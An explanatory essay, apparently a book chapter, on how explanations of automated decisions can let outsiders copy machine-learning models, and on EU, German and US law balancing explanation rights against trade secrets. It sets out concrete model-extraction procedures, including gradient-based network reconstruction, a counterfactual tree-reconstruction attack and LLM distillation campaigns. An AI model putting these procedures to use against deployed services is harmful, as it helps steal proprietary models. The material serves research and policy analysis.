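A company that explains its model's decisions gives away information about the model, and a competitor might collect enough of it to build a copy. Researchers call this model extraction. An exact copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input, and fidelity measures how close an approximate copy comes. Edwards and Veale argue that pedagogical explanations ease this worry, for four reasons:

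1. They need only queries, so trade secrecy is less likely to stand in the way.
2. Nobody can easily use them to construct a model that performs equally well.
3. Most of them concern a single case, so a rebuilt model would work only for people similar to those who received explanations.
4. Statistical controls could prevent an owner from explaining too much to any one person or organisation.

The claim about access is correct, but secrecy depends on what the recipient learns from an explanation, not on the access needed to produce it. An outsider can find the rule "at least two of three" with eight queries, and that rule discloses every decision the lender's model can make.

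How much an explanation reveals also depends on who runs the queries. An outsider who builds an explanation from their own queries learns nothing beyond the answers they already had. When the model's owner builds it, the recipient gets the result of all the owner's queries in a single response, and a LIME explanation can take 5,000 queries. For some models, the explanation keeps most of the information from those queries.

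### One explanation of a linear model

Suppose a lender computes a score from 1,000 numerical inputs:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b.

An outsider who sees scores can recover the weights in the same way as with the original lender, by submitting a record of zeros and then one record for each input. This takes 1,001 queries, one for each unknown number.

If the lender also returns gradients as explanations, one request is enough to recover a linear model. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, and the score for the same record then gives b. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) begins with this case to show how an explanation can reveal the model.

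The trick also works when the model passes its score through a logistic function. Each gradient is then w × a × (1 − a), where a is the output. The original lender's logistic unit gave Ana an output of 0.12 and a gradient of 0.42 for each input, so each weight is 0.42 / (0.12 × 0.88), or about 4. The output of 0.12 corresponds to a score of about −2, and since Ana has one advantage, the threshold must be 6. If she knows what kind of model it is, she can reconstruct the whole model from an explanation of her own refusal.

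Pedagogical explanations can be just as revealing. If the baseline is the average applicant and the method treats the inputs as independent, the Shapley value of an input to a linear score is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average value of input i).

Anyone who knows the average of each input can recover its weight by dividing its SHAP value by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, unless that difference is zero. So KernelSHAP, which only queries the model, can reveal nearly all 1,000 weights in one explanation. The weights are the same for everybody, so the copied model also works for people unlike the applicant.

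How much a counterfactual reveals depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a lender approves applicants when 3x + 4y reaches 25, and an applicant's record is (0, 0). By straight-line distance, the nearest approved record is (3, 4). The changes in x and y are in the same proportion as their weights, and the new record lies on the decision boundary. These two facts determine the whole rule. If distance is instead the sum of the changes, the nearest approved record is (0, 6.25). This reveals the weight of y relative to the threshold, but only that the weight of x is no larger than the weight of y.

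In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that one exact counterfactual reveals a linear classifier with any number of inputs if the distance measure is smooth, as straight-line distance is. They also prove that for measures with corners, such as the sum of absolute changes, p + 1 counterfactuals are enough for p inputs, which is 1,001 for the large lender. The measure that Wachter and colleagues recommended has corners, so it protects a linear model better than straight-line distance does.

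The proofs assume that every input can take any numerical value and that the service returns the exact nearest record. A lender that rounds its figures or treats some variables as fixed violates these assumptions.

### Gradients of neural networks

A neural network is not linear, but a ReLU network is linear in pieces. Milli and colleagues use this to copy a network with one hidden layer of h units and d inputs:

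1. Draw a random line through the space of inputs.
2. Request gradients at points on the line, halving the interval each time, until two points lie very close together but have different gradients. One unit switches on or off between them.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. The difference is that unit's weights, multiplied by its weight in the output, with an unknown sign.
4. Repeat for every unit, then solve a set of equations for the signs.

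With high probability, an attacker who sees gradients can reconstruct the model with on the order of h log h queries, where h is the number of hidden units. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of d × h queries, where d is the number of inputs. For 50 hidden units and 1,000 inputs, these come to about 200 and 50,000 queries, ignoring constant factors. The first figure does not depend on the number of inputs because each gradient contains one number per input. The proof requires exact gradients and a single hidden layer whose units have linearly independent weights.

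For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained copies to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. A copy of a small network that classifies handwritten digits reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For the same kind of network trained on small colour photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad, a common way to reduce noise in saliency maps, gave almost no protection against copying.

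The advantage was smaller for larger networks. Gradients cut the number of queries needed to copy two deeper image networks by a factor of about ten, but helped very little when the copy of one network used the other's architecture. The experiments therefore show a serious risk for small models but provide less evidence about the largest ones. Owners usually compute this kind of explanation from the weights, so the results apply mainly to decompositional methods offered through an online interface.

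### Exact copies of decision trees

Decision trees and random forests have no useful gradients, because their outputs change in steps. Counterfactuals locate those steps directly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) proves that an attacker who can request optimal counterfactuals can reconstruct a tree or forest exactly. The paper's Tree Reconstruction Attack works on one region of the input space at a time. It submits the record at the region's centre and asks for the nearest record within the region that gets a different decision. If there is one, the attack splits the region at the value that changed; otherwise, the whole region has the same decision.

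Suppose a lender scales income and years at the current address to run from 0 to 1, and approves applicants with an income above 0.3 and a residence above 0.4. The attack needs five requests:

| Region | Centre (income, residence) | Decision | Nearest different decision in the region | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | (0.5, 0.5) | approve | (0.5, 0.4) | cut at residence 0.4 |
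| Residence up to 0.4 | (0.5, 0.2) | refuse | none | refuse everyone here |
| Residence above 0.4 | (0.5, 0.7) | approve | (0.3, 0.7) | cut at income 0.3 |
| Residence above 0.4, income up to 0.3 | (0.15, 0.7) | refuse | none | refuse everyone here |
| Residence above 0.4, income above 0.3 | (0.65, 0.7) | approve | none | approve everyone here |

The attacker now has the complete rule and a proof that it is complete. With predictions alone, the attacker could miss a small region of odd predictions, like the one containing Tomas's record, if none of the records they tried fell inside it.

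The number of requests can grow quickly. For n thresholds spread evenly over m inputs, the worst case is

2 × (1 + n/m)ᵐ − 1.

Ten thresholds on two inputs require at most 71 requests, but ten thresholds on ten inputs can require 2,047. Confirming a tree that is already known takes at least 2n + 1 requests for n thresholds, or 21 for either tree. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that repeatedly divides the space in this way has a better worst-case ratio between the requests it makes and the requests needed for confirmation. The number of cases grows with each extra input, so owners of complicated trees have some protection.

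The attack usually did much better than the worst case. Khouna and colleagues tested it on trees trained on public data about income, rearrest, credit card default, German credit and student performance. They compared it with three earlier attacks:

- PathFinding also copies trees exactly. It does not use counterfactuals, but the service must reveal which leaf each record reaches. It usually needed orders of magnitude more queries, though the gap was smaller for large trees with many inputs.
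- CF trains a surrogate on records and their counterfactuals. It can become very accurate but cannot certify that the copy is exact.
- DualCF works like CF but also requests the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gives it records on both sides of the boundary.

On the rearrest data, the new attack needed an average of 74 to 148 requests to copy random forests of 5 to 100 trees. One group of forests averaged more than 9,000 nodes. Khouna and colleagues attribute the low number of requests to redundancy, since many trees in a large forest repeat the same distinctions. The data also had only five inputs, three of them yes-or-no, which leaves few distinct regions to find. The attack might do much worse on forests with dozens of inputs.

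The guarantee depends on a service that answers unlimited requests, accepts invented records, and returns exactly the nearest counterfactual inside any region the attacker specifies. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUTPURSE* that deployed explanation services rarely offer this. A lender, for example, has no reason to let an applicant ask for the nearest approved record with an income below 0.3 and a residence above 0.4.

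### What one applicant's letter reveals

Ana, by contrast, submits her real record and receives one letter, which says that she would have got the loan with a longer residence. She then knows two of the eight entries in the table of decisions, which fit 64 of the 256 rules that the lender could be using. If she also assumes that an advantage never counts against anyone, eight rules remain. If the lender used 100 yes-or-no inputs, the letter would reveal two entries out of about 10³⁰.

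Exact counterfactuals contain slightly more information than this, because every record closer to the applicant's than the counterfactual must get the same decision as the applicant. For a linear model, Otto and colleagues also show how to combine any collection of answers, even if nobody chose the records strategically. For instance, if the lender refuses two applicants, it must also refuse anyone whose record lies on the straight line between theirs.

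If 10,000 refused applicants pooled their letters, they could assemble 20,000 records with known decisions, made up of their own records and the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals would be close to the decision boundary if the lender reports the nearest ones. These records would be useful for training a surrogate model but would contain little about kinds of people who never apply, so Edwards and Veale are largely right that a rebuilt model would cover only people like those who received explanations. This limit would not apply if the lender let anyone explore the model with invented records, as Edwards and Veale recommend.

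### Whether explanations add to what predictions reveal

Many services fall between a single letter and an unlimited supply of exact counterfactuals. They return a prediction with a LIME or SHAP explanation. In a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, define the leak due to the explanation as

success with predictions and explanations − success with predictions alone,

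where the attacker has the same background knowledge and number of queries in both cases. They point out that many studies also change the attack itself, which makes the effect of the explanation hard to isolate.

Counterfactuals and gradients seem to reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to copy a model of people's incomes with about 93 percent fidelity. In another study, a copy of an image classifier took 2.5 million queries to reach 81 percent accuracy with gradients and 20 million without them. But the reviewers found no type of explanation that was unsafe in every setting.

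Magara and colleagues ran a more controlled test on six datasets and five kinds of model. They started from AUTOLYCUS, an attack that uses LIME or SHAP to decide which inputs to vary next. Replacing the explanation's ranking of inputs with a random choice made no systematic difference.

LIME also sorts each numerical input into bins and reports which bin a record falls in, such as "income between €20,000 and €32,000". Using the bin edges to choose new records did help, raising the copy's fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. By default, however, the edges are only the quartiles of the data supplied to LIME, so attackers with similar data could calculate their own edges, and these worked about as well.

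Magara and colleagues then built CUTPURSE, an attack that requests no explanations. It mixes and alters known records to cover more of the input space, and finds the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between an approved record and a refused one. On models with continuous inputs, its copies were 7 percentage points higher in fidelity than the copies AUTOLYCUS made with LIME's bin edges. CUTPURSE's attackers had an easier task than a complete outsider would, because they saw probabilities as well as decisions, had some realistic data and knew what family of model they were copying.

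This result partly supports Edwards and Veale, since rankings from two popular pedagogical methods added little to the risk. It doesn't show that full Shapley values are safe, because the attack uses only their ranking and ignores the numbers, which can reveal a linear model's weights. The result also weakens the claim that copying is difficult, since the predictions alone were enough to copy the model. An owner who already sells predictions therefore cannot keep the model's behaviour secret just by refusing to explain it.

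Edwards and Veale support that claim by arguing that nobody would keep a complex model if a simpler one were equally accurate. But an attacker can use the answers to train another random forest or neural network as complex as the original, since the copy doesn't need to be short or readable.

### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence is to limit the number of requests. With a limit of ten per account, an attacker who needs 148 requests to copy a forest would have to open 15 accounts. Oksuz and colleagues warn that attacks with few queries can look like ordinary use and that one attacker can spread an attack over many identities. Limits work better where each account belongs to a verified person, as at a bank. They also restrict how much honest applicants can explore.

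Edwards and Veale suggest adapting differential privacy. This is a guarantee that one person's data hardly affects what a system releases. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any possible result,

probability of the result with D ≤ e^ε × probability of the result with D′.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection and usually requires more random noise. The guarantee is suited to preventing membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, but not model extraction. A lender's rule summarises thousands of borrowers and should barely change when one of them is removed, so attackers can still copy a model trained with differential privacy, as Oksuz and colleagues point out.

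Private training can make the model less accurate, and it may move the decision boundary so that counterfactuals become harder to act on. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment in which private training at practical settings substantially damaged both classification and explanations. However, *Explanations Leak* (2026), which combines differential privacy with a method for choosing which examples to learn from, found that private training does not necessarily make explanations worse.

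A more direct approach is to add the noise when generating counterfactuals. In a study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, private counterfactuals reduced the success of copying towards the level reached without any counterfactuals. They could not be expected to reduce it below that level, because the attacker still had the predictions.

Applicants bear the burden of the noise. Tomas, who is stuck in a pocket of refusals, needs €2,000 more income to be approved. If noise raises the figure to €3,500, following the advice would get him approved, but he would have to earn €1,500 more than necessary. If noise lowers it to €1,200, he could follow the advice and still be refused. The lender can prevent false advice by checking each altered record against the model before sending it, but applicants may still be told to earn more than they need.

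Offering fewer or less varied counterfactuals also reveals less of the model. Khouna and colleagues found that the CF and DualCF attacks usually worked better with varied counterfactuals than with the nearest ones, because the varied ones covered more of the input space. This wider coverage also helps applicants, because it gives them more options.

Slightly altering other explanations may do little to prevent copying. In one test on images, this changed the accuracy of the copies by less than one percentage point. Attackers can also repeat queries and average the noisy answers, or build their own explanations from the model's predictions. Differential privacy therefore supports Edwards and Veale's argument less than they hoped, and each defence that does hinder copying makes explanations scarcer or less precise.

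### Copying large language models from their answers

The methods used for decision trees could not map every decision of a large language model. Companies can instead train their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The new model has some of the same abilities, but usually not the original's weights or exact behaviour.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which illustrates why limits on individual accounts are a weak defence. Anthropic also says that developers routinely and legitimately distil their own models.

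In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and Anthropic attributed extraction campaigns to seven laboratories. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a similar allegation by OpenAI against Moonshot. Blocking fraudulent accounts would not stop the purchase of other people's conversations with a model, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to prevent than direct querying.

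The accused side disputes the importance of these claims. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese company's research institute, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. The public figures only count exchanges, so they do not establish how closely any resulting model matches Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures also do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry.

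The developers' concern is still evidence that answers alone have commercial value to a competitor. Explanatory text may have more value. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, mentions one operation with 151 million exchanges that targeted Claude's chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before answering. Such text can help train another model even if it doesn't accurately describe how the first model works.

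### Applicants who game a disclosed rule

Owners also fear that applicants will use explanations to get decisions they should not get. Milli and colleagues list this as a valid reason for secrecy, because a model that people can game may become less accurate. Gaming a model requires far less information than copying it, since Ana's letter already names one change that would get her approved.

Edwards and Veale think the fear of gaming is overstated. They accept that people give social media sites false birthdates and locations, but doubt that gaming matters much in criminal justice. Evidence that harsher sentences deter crime is patchy, so people are unlikely to change their lives to suit a risk score that a court will use only after they are arrested. A prisoner might take a course to improve a parole score, but this counts as gaming only if the course does no good in itself.

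They add two objections to relying on secrecy. If a system works only while its logic stays hidden, people with money and power have probably found out more about it than others. A system that cannot be gamed because it uses only characteristics people cannot change, such as race, may not be fair. CUTPURSE, published nine years later, supports their suspicion about hidden logic by showing how much an outsider with some data can learn from predictions alone. It did not test whether anyone uses such knowledge to game a system.

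The reply is strongest when changing an input also changes the outcome that the model predicts. For example, an applicant who finds steady work becomes more likely to repay. The reply is weaker for inputs that are only correlated with repayment. Suppose people who click slowly repay less often because many of them are filling in the form in distress. If the lender discloses that slow clicking counts against applicants, they will click faster without becoming more likely to repay, and click speed will stop being a useful input.

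Applicants can also lie about an input, though some lies are easy to catch. Of the 40 past borrowers with Ana's record, 26 defaulted, so if 100 similar people invented a long residence and the lender believed them, it could expect about 65 defaults. Asking for proof of address would prevent most of this without hiding the rule. A lender can therefore estimate the danger of revealing each input by asking how easily people can change or fake it and whether a real change would make them more likely to repay.

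### A ranking of disclosures

Disclosures can be ranked by how many of a model's decisions a recipient could reproduce:

| Rank | Disclosure | What it usually reveals | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full disclosure of the model | Every decision and the process behind it | None |
| 2 | Open explanation service with no limits | Every decision of many linear and tree models, and an approximation of others | Models with many inputs and thresholds may require too many requests |
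| 3 | Summary of the internal parts, such as importance scores | A few general tendencies | A complete list of rules reveals every decision |
| 4 | Single explanation | The decision on one record and on a few others | A gradient or exact counterfactual can reveal a whole linear model |

The middle two swap places if the secret is how the model works internally. An engineer could explain in one sentence whether a lender's model adds up advantages or shortfalls, but no number of queries could reveal this.

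## What the law lets a company keep secret

In the European Union, a company can't refuse to explain an automated decision just because the explanation would reveal something about its model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over the data that organisations hold about them, conflicts here with the Trade Secrets Directive, which protects confidential business information.

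Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. It applies at least to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Article 22 usually also lets people contest such a decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Under Recital 63, in the regulation's preamble, access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead a company to refuse all information.

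The directive defines a trade secret as information that meets three conditions:

- people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The rule "at least two of three" could qualify as a trade secret if the lender keeps it confidential and competitors would pay for it. The claim is weaker if the lender lets anyone query the model, because eight queries are enough to work out the rule. The directive treats testing a publicly available product as a lawful way to discover a secret, though a company's terms of use may forbid it. Ana learns from her letter that she would have got the loan with a longer residence. That explanation is much harder to call a trade secret, because one such sentence has little value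 to a competitor.

### A refused phone contract

The leading case on how these rules fit together is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

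The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

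CK would have learned very little even from an accurate statement about equal weighting. Ana's lender also gives its three inputs equal weight. It refuses her with a threshold of two advantages, but would approve her if the threshold were one. "We weight everything equally" is true in both cases, and it reveals neither the threshold nor which of her characteristics counted against her.

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had broken the law by not explaining the logic or at least giving adequate reasons why it could not. The agency provided nothing more, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered the duty fulfilled. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum list was long:

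- the personal data that the agency had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages that all score alike;
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check the other information.

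The first and third items are subject-centric. The formula and the intervals describe the whole model, and anyone who had them could reproduce every score. The last item would help CK check that the agency applied the same rule to other people, but it would also give her information about strangers.

The Vienna court thought that no one could verify the agency's account without this much disclosure. It asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required that disclosure, and what should happen if the information included trade secrets or other people's data.

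### What the Court of Justice decided

When Edwards and Veale wrote in 2017, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice later held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The explanation's main purpose is to let people use their right to contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

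| Paragraphs | Holding | What it would mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 58, 65 | The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied | The lender could write that it counts three advantages, requires two and found one |
| 59 | A complex formula alone is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step | The lender could not simply send her its weights or its code |
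| 61 | The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, however complex the process | The lender must name income, past default and residence |
| 62 | For profiling like CK's, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result | The lender could write that it would have approved her with a longer residence |
| 74–76 | If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person sees | A judge or regulator could examine the lender's full rule |

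Under paragraph 59, more disclosure does not always make a better explanation. The court held that merely sending a formula does not fulfil the duty, though it did not forbid companies from disclosing one. A lender that publishes all its weights has provided a complete decompositional account, but this does not satisfy the right if Ana cannot follow it.

Paragraph 62 favours a subject-centric answer, close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2017. Such an answer suits companies because it usually reveals little of the model. But the wording is only that the Vienna court "could" find such information transparent and intelligible enough, so one counterfactual may not always satisfy the right. Tomas could argue that accurate advice to wait another year does not explain the principles behind his pocket of refusals.

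A practical obstacle also arises when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. A credit agency can work out how CK's score would change if she were older or lived elsewhere. To tell her which change would have got her the contract, it also needs the phone operator's cut-off. The operator knows the cut-off but may not know how the agency calculates the score, so a full counterfactual may require information from both.

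### Whether a surrogate is enough

The questions before the court did not concern surrogates, and lawyers could use the judgment to argue either way about them.

The words "actually applied" count against surrogates. A surrogate that describes lender B as adding up advantages can match all its yes-or-no decisions, even though lender B actually applies pair detectors. It is even harder for a surrogate to meet the requirement to make clear which data the company used. A surrogate may give weight to a postcode that the model ignores, because postcodes are correlated with income. It may also leave out an input the model uses, as LIME's two-input explanation left out Ana's income.

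In CK's case, the agency gave her a simple account that did not match the result of the actual assessment, and the Court of Justice held that any such difference would need explaining.

However, the court accepted that it might be enough to state how different data would have changed the decision, which can be established by queries alone. The court also relied on official guidelines that ask companies for simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, "not necessarily a complex explanation of the algorithms used". A short account of a large neural network has to simplify, so if every simplification broke the law, companies could hardly use such networks for these decisions. The judgment does not go that far, though Rudin, who wants simple models in high-stakes decisions, might welcome that result.

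The purpose of the right also somewhat supports using surrogates. To contest a refusal based on somebody else's default, Ana needs to know that the default counted against her, but not whether the lender's software adds up advantages or checks pairs.

The case against surrogates is stronger when a company offers nothing else. The company can also provide a counterfactual checked against the real model, which describes the model's actual behavior, and list the inputs from its own documentation. It could then add a surrogate as an approximate account of the general logic, stating the surrogate's fidelity and known exceptions. An explanation that names the wrong data would fail on either reading of the judgment.

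Some legal scholars doubt that even accurate technical explanations can serve the law's purpose. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues consider cases where the company and the recipient have opposing interests. The company chooses the explanation method and its settings, different choices produce different explanations, and the recipient cannot establish which is right. A rule against false explanations would still let Ana's lender pick the more convenient of her two true counterfactuals.

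### Secrets for a judge or regulator

Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must hand the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law denied people access, as a general rule, if it would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a provision, because a member state can't fix the outcome of this balancing in advance.

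Confidential review therefore lets somebody inspect the model without making it public. Supervisory authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The directive lists measures that courts can take in trade secret lawsuits, such as limiting who sees a document, restricting access to hearings and publishing a version of the judgment without the secret passages. The Vienna court had asked whether it could handle CK's case in a similar way.

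A regulator can combine evidence that an applicant cannot get. It could run the lender's code on a sample of other people's records and check whether the results match the decisions the lender actually sent out. This would reveal whether the lender secretly used a stricter model for one district. The regulator could then tell Ana whether her explanation is correct without showing her the code or anyone else's record.

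The reviewer must still be able to understand the material. The Vienna court needed an expert for an ordinary credit score, and Mahale found that analyses of even a small language model often lead to different conclusions. The person affected also has to trust a check they cannot repeat.

The process can also be slow. In CK's dispute over €10 a month, the Court of Justice gave its answer in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian federal court had ruled in CK's favour. The judges in Vienna then had to apply that answer to the case.

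### The SCHUFA rulings

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, applied these principles on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA, a large credit bureau. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to meet their obligations by comparing their data with data on groups who had similar records in the past. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), SCHUFA sorts the data into types, such as past payment defaults, recent credit activity, current credit use and length of credit history.

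In 2023 SCHUFA sent each of the four claimants a letter with a table of the scores it had passed to companies over the previous year. The table included a risk rating for each type of data, but the claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one man whose estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent across enquiries from the same bank, a difference the letter did not explain.

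The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including weightings. The Federal Court of Justice set those orders aside and sent all four cases back to Dresden. SCHUFA won its appeals, but the court's reasoning was much less favourable to it than the result.

The court held that people have a right to an explanation of how a bureau calculated their score only if the score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences, such as a refused contract. People normally have to prove this, which is difficult because they cannot see how a bank reaches its decisions, so the court made the proof easier. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that it is enough at first to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. Rijo reports that the judges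 named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof.

Where the right applies, the 2023 letters were not enough. SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. It cannot refuse by claiming in general terms that this would reveal a protected algorithm.

This duty has two parts, one for each subject an explanation can have. The ratings concern one person, while the weighting is part of the model's general logic. Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed only the weighting, which it said was equal. If a bureau told Ana that it rated her income as good and her payment history and residence as poor, and that all three counted equally, she could see why her score was low.

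This is a considerable change from German law before the GDPR. In 2014 the same court protected the score formula and its weightings as trade secrets, according to lecture slides by Blasek (2025). SCHUFA could still keep much of its method secret after the new rulings. Blasek counts more than 250 criteria behind SCHUFA's six industry-specific scores, and a competitor could not rebuild such a system from a few weights for broad types of data.

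The court left several matters to Dresden:

- whether each score was decisive for an unfavourable decision;
- how much detail SCHUFA must provide where it was;
- the claimants' requests, two parts of which were too vague and need rewriting;
- the claimants' legal costs.

The judges also questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. No company uses that score to make a decision, so it may have no consequences that would trigger the right.

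In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a guest commentary on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the easier proof but criticises the rest. Banks used to blame SCHUFA for refusals, while SCHUFA said the decision was the bank's. The Court of Justice partly ended this in December 2023, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines whether somebody gets a contract. Hubrig thinks the new presumption removes the remaining obstacle of proving what happened inside the bank.

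She objects that people can now demand the calculation only after it has harmed them. She argues that this reduces a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage, and that citizens should be able to examine such systems before the systems exclude them. Under the ruling, Ana could not demand the weighting before applying for a loan, when it might help her decide whether to apply.

The wording of Article 15(1)(h) partly supports the German court, because it ties the right to automated decisions with serious effects. But it requires the information "at least" in those cases, which leaves room for a broader right. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR also address part of Hubrig's concern. Companies that make such decisions must provide meaningful information about the logic when they collect personal data, or soon after they obtain it from another source. There may be no individual decision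 to explain then, so the information has to be largely model-centric.

SCHUFA has meanwhile introduced a new score with twelve stated criteria. A credit bureau can thus reduce the conflict between explanation and secrecy by choosing a simpler model, although Hubrig doubts that the new score is as transparent as SCHUFA claims.

### Changes to European law

A new scoring provision in Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November 2026, a month after the rulings. An earlier government draft would have required companies to explain which data they used, how they weighted the most influential criteria, how much the score means and who received it. That draft lapsed, but Blasek still expected the law to move in this direction.

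Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. A person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

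Article 86 could help people whom the GDPR does not protect. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply even if a bank employee considered the score and made the final decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it does not replace the GDPR. The person would send the request to the bank, not to the company that developed the system.

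In 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it relies on the definition of a high-risk system, which is among the postponed rules. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Another would make it easier to justify automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. The proposal did not change the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The proposed change to the right of access was still under discussion in March 2026, according to Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht*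 (2026).

The first change could matter to people who request explanations to study a system. If 10,000 refused applicants pooled their letters to find out how a lender's model works, the lender might argue that they were abusing the right. The applicants could reply that the right exists to let people check how a company uses their data.

### Reasons for refusal in American law

American credit law requires less information but applies more widely. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants that they can request them. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

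Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a "specific" reason does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lawful letter to Ana could therefore list only "past default" and "length of residence". She would not learn that correcting either one would have been enough. A European lender relying on paragraph 62 would have to make this clear for at least one of them.

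The American rule is firmer in one respect. The lender must give its actual reasons for a refusal, and they must relate to factors its system scored. A letter that gave the applicant's postcode as a reason, based on a surrogate model, would be unlawful if the lender's own model did not use postcodes. The lender must also disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the commentary's example of the age of a car. Similarly, a lender that penalised slow clicking would have to say so if this was a principal reason for the refusal.

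In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer credit, stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for their decisions. A lender therefore cannot lawfully use such an algorithm to make decisions if it cannot identify the specific reasons for them. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty remains because it comes from the act and the regulation.

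In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas question how much such reasons achieve. They argue that people usually want an explanation so they can judge whether a decision was justified. A description of the model's rule may not let them do this, particularly if the rule rests on a statistical pattern that makes no intuitive sense. Selbst and Barocas recommend that companies also document why they built the model as they did, including their choice of data and goals. An applicant penalised for slow clicking could then dispute those choices as well as the accuracy of the timing.

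Public bodies in the United States must also meet constitutional requirements. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a 2017 federal case in Texas, concerned scores meant to measure how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. A private company calculated the scores and treated its equations and source code as trade secrets. The school district used the scores when deciding which teachers to dismiss, although it could not check them itself.

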